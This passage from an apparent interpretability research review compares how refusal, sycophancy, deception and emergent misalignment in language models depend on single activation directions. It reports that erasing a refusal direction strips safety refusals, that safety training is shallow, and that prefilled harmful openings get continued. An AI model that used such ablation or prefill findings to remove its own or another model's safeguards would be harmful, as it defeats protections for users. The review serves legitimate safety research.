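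Steering the residual stream helped much less than that accuracy would suggest. The table shows how often each model's answer was correct after the user challenged it.

| Intervention | Gemma-3 4B | Llama-3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6% | 37.2% |
| Residual stream | 46.9% | 39.0% |
| Selected attention heads | 53.6% | 49.3% |
| Random direction in attention heads | 42.7% | 39.0% |
| Random direction in MLP layers | 45.1% | 42.0% |
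| An instruction to stay truthful | 48.1% | 48.2% |

In Llama, steering the residual stream worked no better than steering along random directions. Steering the heads worked better than random directions and reduced the share of correct answers that the model abandoned from 51.7 to 25.0 per cent. In Gemma, that share fell only from 40.7 to 34.4 per cent.

Genadi and colleagues conclude that sycophancy is best controlled in a small set of attention heads. But a head in a model like Llama writes to the residual stream through a fixed linear map, so adding a constant vector to its output is equivalent to adding some other vector to the stream at that layer. Some set of directions in the stream, one for each layer involved, must therefore work just as well. The classifiers may have picked the wrong directions, or the researchers may have needed to steer several layers at once. The result shows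 that reading sycophancy from the stream was a poor way to find these directions, but not that they don't exist.

Sycophancy also seems to cover several behaviours. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) computed difference-in-means directions for agreeing with a false claim, agreeing with a true one, and praising the user. In Qwen3 30B, the two agreement directions were almost identical in early layers (cosine 0.99) and nearly perpendicular by layer 25 (0.07). Steering towards false agreement changed the rate of false agreement by an average of 16.6 percentage points across layers, and changed the rates of the other two behaviours by at most about 1 point. The behaviours were less separable in Llama-3.1 8B, where steering that changed the rate of praise by 38.8 points also changed the rate of one of the others by 7.9.

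They also removed each behaviour's subspace, but only to check whether the other behaviours could still be detected and steered. The experiment doesn't show whether removing the sycophancy direction stops a model from being sycophantic. That would have been hard to test on their main dataset, because the unsteered model almost never agreed with a false claim there.

The directions for sycophancy about facts and sycophancy about opinions may be more distinct in some models than in others. According to *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), the two directions were nearly interchangeable in Gemma-3 12B, with a cosine similarity of 0.84. In Llama-3.1 8B, the opinion direction changed the rate of opinion sycophancy by 59 percentage points, while the factual direction changed it by 19.

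Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, give a good reason to be careful with all such directions. They looked for a direction that predicts, before a model replies to a challenge, whether it will give up a correct answer. In a pilot with Qwen 2.5 1.5B, their direction ranked a reply in which the model gave in above one in which it held firm 81 per cent of the time on the same examples they had used to compute the direction. On held-out questions, the figure fell to 53 per cent, which is about chance.

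With more data, the best held-out figures were 58 per cent in Qwen and 55 per cent in Llama-3.2 1B. The same procedure detected with 100 per cent accuracy whether a challenge was present, so it could find a strong direction when one existed. The researchers had decided in advance to run an ablation only if the held-out figure reached 70 per cent, so they never ran one.

Their result conflicts less with Genadi and colleagues' 99.6 per cent than it seems to. They read the activations before the reply began, while Genadi and colleagues compared examples that included the sycophantic or honest reply, and recognising that a model has given in is easier than predicting that it will. The failure to predict also doesn't show that no direction matters, because a direction that was equally active in every case would predict nothing but could still be necessary for giving in.

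### Deception

*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) reports the widest gap between detecting a behaviour and steering it. A classifier trained on one family of small models ranked lies above honest answers 93 per cent of the time in two other families. But adding the deception direction to an honest run produced incoherent text and no coherent lies in eight attempts. Subtracting it from a deceptive run failed to restore the truth in all eight attempts.

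The steering result is weak evidence because it rests on only eight attempts each way. The reading result may partly reflect the prompts, since most of the lies came from asking the model to play a fictional game, and the classifier could have learned to recognise the game. When Nyoma changed both the model and the way of eliciting lies, the figure fell to 82 per cent. This suggests that the classifier detects some deception beyond the prompt's format, but it doesn't show that the direction causes lying.

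Bajwa and Poesio controlled for wording more tightly by having the model read identical text after an instruction to be honest or deceptive. They found that difference-in-means directions steered deception better than classifiers did, and that two measures of steering can disagree outright, because changing how a model assesses a situation isn't the same as changing what it does. *The Point of No Return* (2026) steers deception at selected attention heads, using activations from the sentence in which the model commits itself to a deceptive plan. As with the sycophancy results, this work doesn't show whether a model could still deceive without those directions.

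### Comparing the evidence

A very small deletion can largely stop induction and answering "Yes" to true statements, as it can refusal. The evidence on sycophancy and deception comes from reading and steering, so we can't yet cite them as behaviours that survive deletion. Emergent misalignment comes closest to contrasting with refusal, because much of it remained after ablation, but the ablations covered fewer layers than those used on refusal.

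Researchers are also more likely to publish a direction that works than one that doesn't, so the list of successes probably overstates how many behaviours depend on a single direction.

| Behaviour | Grain | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests (Arditi and colleagues) | One direction | Erased at every layer | Refusals fell sharply in 13 models |
| Factual recall (McGrath and colleagues) | Whole layers | Ablated | Later layers restored about 70% of the loss from middle layers |
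| Induction (Wang) | Two-dimensional subspace | Deleted | 82–96% of the behaviour lost in six models |
| Answering "Yes" to true statements (Yu, Bulusu and colleagues) | One direction from a five-dimensional cone | Ablated | At least 97% of answers flipped in two models, 27% in a smaller one |
| True-or-false verdicts (Ahmad and colleagues) | One or two neurons | Swapped with values from the opposite statement | Score fell by 53–57%, but still favoured the right verdict on average |
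| Declining for lack of knowledge (Kazei) | One feature | Steered | Refusal opening in 30 of 30 cases, full refusal in about a third |
| Wrong answers (Kazei) | Features and one direction | Read and steered | No marker found and no clear steering effect |
| Emergent misalignment (Li and colleagues) | One direction | Ablated | From 4.48% to 1.30%, or up to 15.28% with another model's direction |
| Emergent misalignment (Nadaf) | Small subspace | Erased at three layers after training | Reduced by 36% |
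| Character traits (persona vectors) | One direction per trait | Read and steered | Fine-tuning shifts models along the directions |
| Abandoning correct answers (Genadi and colleagues) | Selected attention heads | Steered | From 51.7% to 25.0% in Llama, 40.7% to 34.4% in Gemma |
| False agreement and praise (Vennemeyer and colleagues) | One direction each | Steered | Largely separate effects |
| Giving in to a challenge (Aamir and Bin Adil) | One direction | Read only | Prediction close to chance |
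| Deception (Nyoma) | One direction | Read and steered | Detected across model families, but no successful steering in eight attempts each way |

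## Why might refusal be easier to remove than other behaviours?

Refusal may not be unique, because very small deletions can also largely stop induction. But refusal is the best-documented case, and researchers have suggested several reasons why it depends so heavily on one direction. Some concern safety training, and others would apply to almost any simple behaviour that a model learns late.

### Chat training adds refusal late

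Developers first pretrain a language model to predict enormous amounts of text, which produces a base model. They then turn it into a chat model through post-training, which is much shorter and usually combines fine-tuning on example conversations with rewards for preferred answers. If refusal comes from post-training, it may be a small addition with few connections to the rest of the model. In that case, the base model should lack the refusal direction, and behaviours learned in pretraining should be harder to delete.

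Reblitz-Richardson looked for the refusal direction in OLMo-3 7B because Ai2 has released copies of the model saved throughout its training. A difference-in-means direction from the base model had a cosine of only 0.155 with the chat model's refusal direction. Random directions with the same covariance as the activations mostly stayed below 0.07, so the base model had a weak precursor. This precursor did not move towards the later refusal direction during the last stage of pretraining, when the cosine stayed between 0.139 and 0.155 across 13 saved copies.

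By contrast, a three-dimensional subspace that separates moral from neutral text formed early in pretraining. Reblitz-Richardson reports a cosine of 0.999 as a measure of how settled it was by the end of pretraining. Fine-tuning then rotated it to a cosine of 0.757 with its earlier form. The 0.757 is the fairer comparison with the refusal direction's 0.155, because both measure change across post-training, and the gap is still large. Some of the gap may arise because the moral subspace was measured on ordinary text, while the refusal direction was measured at a formatting token that gets its role mainly from chat training.

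Activations also vary less along the refusal direction than along at least 90 per cent of comparable random directions. The direction therefore carries little other information, which could explain why erasing it does so little damage. This low variance doesn't explain why nothing else in the model produces refusals once the direction is erased.

In one of the ablation tests on OLMo-3, refusals fell from 25 per cent of requests to zero, while accuracy on moral judgments changed by only two percentage points. The starting rate is low, partly because the test included borderline requests. A model that refuses so rarely may refuse by only a narrow margin, which would make its refusals easy to remove. That can't be the general reason, though, because a similar edit eliminated refusal in Qwen 2.5 7B, which had refused every harmful request.

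### Refusal before chat training

Base models sometimes refuse too. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, gave 100 harmful requests to three base models, which refused 48 per cent on average. The corresponding chat models refused 90 per cent. The base models refused only 3 per cent of harmless requests. In the base versions of Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, erasing the chat model's refusal direction nearly eliminated these refusals. Kissane and colleagues concluded that chat training had strengthened a mechanism these models already had.

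Lawrence Chan objected in a comment that these may not be base models in the usual sense. Gemma 2's developers filtered unsafe text out of its pretraining data, and the Qwen team has used earlier models to write training text for later ones. The models could therefore have learned chat-style refusals before anyone trained them to chat.

LLaMA 1 7B is a better test because its pretraining data predates ChatGPT. It bluntly refused about half of the harmful requests, and erasing the refusal direction did not stop it from refusing. Erasing the direction worked in Vicuna 7B, a chat model built on LLaMA 1, but only if the researchers computed it from Vicuna rather than LLaMA 1. In this pair, dependence on a single direction seems to have come with chat training, although the base model already refused. The evidence is thin, because LLaMA 1 sometimes just repeated the request and the method may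 have failed to find its refusal direction.

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, found a similar asymmetry in Llama 3.1 8B, where post-training kept the direction for truthfulness but largely replaced the one for refusal. Erasing the chat model's own refusal direction reduced its refusals from 98 to 1 per cent, while erasing the base model's refusal direction from the chat model reduced them only to 95 per cent. The base model's truthfulness direction, however, changed the chat model's "true" and "false" verdicts about as well as the chat model's own did.

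Both studies could be right if post-training mainly changes what triggers a refusal and leaves much of the processing after the trigger intact. A direction from a chat model could then work in its base model, but a direction from the base model would no longer match the chat model's trigger.

One of Du and colleagues' results fits less well with the idea that refusal is a thin addition. In a version of Llama 3.1 8B whose only post-training was supervised fine-tuning, erasing the model's own refusal direction reduced refusals only from 99 to 79 per cent, although less post-training ought to mean a thinner mechanism. Perhaps they found a poor direction for that model, or its training examples differed in some way that matters.

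The most direct test of whether timing matters would be to teach refusal earlier. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) found that refusal in a small model survived the removal of a direction better when pretraining had combined several kinds of safety data. Some of the versions that lost refusal more easily also had safety data in pretraining, so the variety of the data may matter more than its timing.

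### A narrow signal of harm

Reblitz-Richardson also asked what information refusal depends on. The experiment used pairs of matched requests, such as one about embezzling an employer's funds and one about managing them honestly. Copying activations from one request to the other changed the model's refusal signal. Reblitz-Richardson then copied only the part of the activations that lay within a set of moral directions, and measured how much of the full effect remained as more directions were added to the set. A parallel test measured the effect on the model's moral judgments.

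| Part copied | Share of the effect on refusal | Share of the effect on moral judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 moral direction | 3% | 5% |
| 3 moral directions | 27% | 46% |
| 8 moral directions | 22% | 59% |
| 16 moral directions | 24% | 66% |
| The harm direction alone | 33% | Not given |

Adding moral directions beyond the third increased the effect on judgment but not on refusal, and a single direction for harm did at least as well as all 16. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that OLMo-3 refuses because of a narrow signal of harm and makes little use of its wider moral representation. If so, an edit would only need to interrupt that signal to remove refusal.

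This causal test covers one model and uses 42 pairs of requests for the refusal results. The only confidence interval reported for the gap between refusal and judgment includes zero. In Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, the moral subspace accounted for 85 per cent of the effect on refusal and 79 per cent of the effect on judgment. Llama is also the model in which a one-layer edit only halved refusals, and that edit lowered its accuracy on moral judgments from 75 to 60 per cent. Perhaps refusal is harder to remove without side effects when it depends on broader inputs.

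GPT-OSS is an exception to this pattern. Its refusal direction is also mostly aligned with harm, but no single direction tested removed its refusals without ruining the output. What goes into a decision is also separate from how the decision reaches the output. A model could use everything it has learned about morality to decide whether to refuse and still pass that decision through one direction, which would be just as easy to erase.

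### A yes-or-no choice at one token

A chat model usually has to choose between answering and refusing before it writes its first word. It can base that choice on the activations at a formatting token just before the response. A choice made at a single point may be easier to disrupt than one made repeatedly.

Reblitz-Richardson measured how many dimensions the activations at this token effectively use. The measure, called the participation ratio, is

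$$\frac{\left(\sum_i v_i\right)^2}{\sum_i v_i^2},$$

where $v_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal axis of the activations. If ten axes carry equal variance and the rest carry none, the ratio is 10. If one axis carries nearly all of it, the ratio is close to 1. The results were 14.7 in OLMo-3, 8.6 in Qwen 2.5 7B, 10.2 in Llama 3.1 8B and 12.8 in GPT-OSS. At tokens within ordinary text, the ratio was mostly above 30.

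If this narrowness made refusal easy to remove, other choices made at the same token should be easy to remove too. When OLMo-3 makes a moral judgment, a direction at this token separates approval from disapproval. That direction is nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction, with a cosine of 0.10. The narrow channel therefore seems to be a general feature of the point where a chat model starts its reply, rather than something specific to safety.

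Erasing the judgment direction at one layer did not reduce OLMo-3's accuracy on moral questions, which was 74 per cent before and 76 per cent after. Erasing the refusal direction in the same way did not stop refusals either, so these results don't show that refusal is easier to remove. A fair comparison would apply the weight edit that did stop refusals to the judgment direction. Moral judgment and refusal also aren't fully separate, since erasing the judgment direction raised refusals from 62 to 74 out of 100 requests.

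A narrow channel alone can't make refusal easy to remove. The channel in GPT-OSS is about as narrow as the others, and even nine dimensions leave room for a spare direction.

The choice of whether to refuse may also occur at a single token but across several layers. In Llama, Reblitz-Richardson found that replacing a request's harmful content with harmless content at layers 8 to 14 lowered the refusal signal, but doing so at layer 16 did not. By then, the refusal seems to be settled.

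*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) offers further evidence that the position matters. The study took partly written answers and inserted the formatting tokens that normally introduce an answer. Harmful and harmless cases were much easier to tell apart at these tokens than at the last token the model had written, and the difference grew as the answers got longer. A model may therefore have information about harm throughout its answer but express it clearly only at the kind of token where it was trained to choose. The study measured only what can be read from the activations, so it doesn't show that the model would act on the information.

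### Training on the first few words

Safety training may also be shallow in the sense that it mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared how base and chat models predicted each successive token of harmful answers to 330 requests. The models' predictions differed much more for the first few tokens than for later ones.

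Changing the opening of a reply is nearly enough to make a base model look safe. The base version of Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 68.6 per cent of the requests. Starting its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot" cut this to 2.1 per cent. In Gemma 7B the rate fell from 85.4 to 1.0 per cent. A base model has already learned from ordinary text that people who begin this way don't go on to help, so safety training only has to make the opening more likely. The chat versions of both models used one of a few stock openings in about 96 per cent of their replies. Kazei's experiment, in which one feature selected the word "As" and ordinary text prediction produced the rest of the reply, seems to be a small-scale example of the same thing.

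Qi and colleagues suggest two reasons why training might stop there. People who write example refusals don't start with part of a harmful answer and then switch to refusing. And in reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to refuse at once almost never produces a harmful opening, so training almost never penalises it for continuing one.

A model that could refuse partway through its answer would have a backup if it failed to refuse at the start. Chat models mostly seem to lack this backup. Once researchers had supplied enough of a harmful answer, the models they tested continued it more than half the time.

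But shallow training doesn't explain why the refusal signal should lie along a single direction. Directional ablation applies to every token, so it would also remove later refusals that used the same direction. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, proposes a connection between the two. When a model trains on a refusal that begins with token $r$, the gradient at its last layer is

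$$g = Wp - w_r,$$

where $w_r$ is the output vector for that token and $Wp$ is the average of all the tokens' output vectors, weighted by the model's predictions. If every refusal in the training data starts with the same token, every gradient contains the same term, $-w_r$. Training then pushes the activations for all harmful requests in roughly the same direction.

Labunets measures this concentration with stable rank. For the first words of the training refusals, it equals 1 divided by the share of the most common word. If 90 per cent of refusals start with "I", the stable rank is about 1.1, and if four openings are equally common, it is 4. In OLMo-2 1B, the changes produced by these gradients partly aligned with the refusal direction. More varied openings went with a higher stable rank and made ablating a single direction less effective.

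This may also explain why Abu Shairah and colleagues' retrained models resisted ablation. Their refusals began by describing the topic, so the openings presumably varied between requests. That variety may have mattered more than the refusals' length.

Labunets's evidence comes from one small model, and this kind of resistance can occur without redundancy. Suppose half of the requests trigger one refusal opening through direction $a$ and the rest trigger another through direction $b$. Erasing $a$ would leave half of the refusals in place, even though no request has a second route to refusal.

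The mathematical explanations of shallow training aren't specific to safety. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) argues that it occurs because the usual training methods all sum their loss token by token, which gives early tokens stronger gradients. According to *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026), if the first training step leaves predictions at late positions close to the base model's, later steps will tend to do the same. Both arguments should apply to a model learning any fixed opening, such as a greeting.

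Safety training also doesn't have to be shallow. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that presenting the training examples in stages suppressed harmful text at tokens 20 to 100 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training. Deeper training might also protect against ablation. Qi and colleagues proposed training on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. This was one of the methods that resisted ablation in Coalson and Hong's comparison, but it also led to many more refusals of harmless requests.

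### Backups may need a reason to form

Another possible explanation is that pretraining favours backup routes and brief fine-tuning doesn't. This conjecture builds on an earlier one by McGrath and colleagues, that training occasionally breaks a component and so acts as a kind of "natural dropout". They also mentioned superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, as another possible cause of self-repair.

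Pretraining involves a huge number of updates, so redundant mechanisms have many chances to form by accident. Fine-tuning a model to refuse takes far fewer updates. Once one route to refusal works on nearly all the training examples, there is little error left to correct, so training is unlikely to produce another.

If natural dropout during pretraining makes behaviours redundant, behaviours learned in pretraining should survive the loss of a direction. Induction is a counterexample, since models learn it in pretraining but lose most of it when a two-dimensional subspace is deleted. But natural dropout may produce spare components without producing spare directions. An update that breaks a component damages one head or layer, and a second head writing along the same direction would be an adequate backup.

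There is better evidence that training pressure can create new routes to refusal. Coalson and Hong's training repeatedly erased refusal directions, a deliberate version of the damage that McGrath and colleagues imagined. After training, four to six of the ten directions in the Llama and Gemma models could each still induce some refusal when added alone. This shows what a model can learn when training penalises dependence on one direction, but not that ordinary pretraining applies such a penalty.

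### Refusal may just be easier to study

Refusal may also look unusual because researchers found its direction first. Existing datasets contained harmful and harmless requests, and stock phrases made refusals easy to count. Few other behaviours have such clearly contrasting examples and are also so easy to measure. Du and colleagues, for instance, wanted to study how models follow instructions, the main ability that post-training is meant to improve, but left it for later because they found it tricky even to define.

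Steering also works less well on datasets where the activations for the two contrasted kinds of example overlap, according to earlier findings cited in *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026). A weak result for a behaviour such as sycophancy might therefore reflect a poor estimate of the direction, even if the model depends on a single direction for that behaviour as heavily as it does for refusal.

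If selection is the main reason refusal stands out, equally careful searches should find critical directions for many other behaviours. Induction and answering "Yes" to true statements already fit this prediction, but two cases are too few to show that refusal is typical.

Selection could explain why refusal looks special, but it can't explain why erasing its direction works.

### How to separate the explanations

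Few of these explanations are specific to safety. The clearest exception is the narrow signal of harm, but even that could reflect a general tendency of fine-tuning to attach a new behaviour to whatever cue is easiest to use. Repeated openings are typical of refusals, but any reply with a fixed opening would have the same effect on the gradients. The remaining explanations are that refusal is trained late, that it is decided at one token, and that training creates no pressure to form backups. These would apply to any choice between two behaviours taught in the same way.

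Existing studies vary only some of the relevant factors. Nguyen and colleagues trained the same three base models to refuse by different methods. In Llama and Qwen, the difference between harmful and harmless activations peaked in the middle layers after ordinary fine-tuning or preference training, but rose gradually through the network when the training examples included reasoning about a request's safety. The training method therefore affects how refusal is represented. But all the models learned to refuse harmful requests, so the study can't show whether these methods would produce the same patterns for a harmless behaviour.

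A better experiment would use one base model with known pretraining data and teach separate copies three behaviours:

- refusing harmful requests
- declining requests about cooking, in the same words
- answering requests about cooking but always using metric units, a choice that comes up repeatedly within an answer

The researchers would train some copies on examples mixed into pretraining, and others on the same examples only at the end. They would also vary the opening words of the refusals and, for some copies, randomly remove parts of the activations during training. They would then look for one direction per behaviour, using the same method each time, and erase it at every layer.

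| Main cause | Expected result of erasing the direction |
|---|---|
| Something specific to harm | Refusals of harmful requests stop, but refusals of cooking requests continue |
| Late training | Both kinds of refusal stop if taught at the end, but continue if taught in pretraining |
| A choice at one token | Both kinds of refusal stop whenever they were taught, but the use of metric units continues |
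| Repeated openings | Both kinds of refusal stop if the openings were fixed, but many continue if they varied |
| No pressure for backups | Both kinds of refusal stop after ordinary training, but continue after training with random removals |
| Selection by researchers | All three behaviours stop |

The causes could combine, so a mixed result is likely. The copies would also have to show their behaviours equally often and by a similar margin before ablation. Otherwise, a weakly learned behaviour would seem to depend on one direction just because it was easy to stop.
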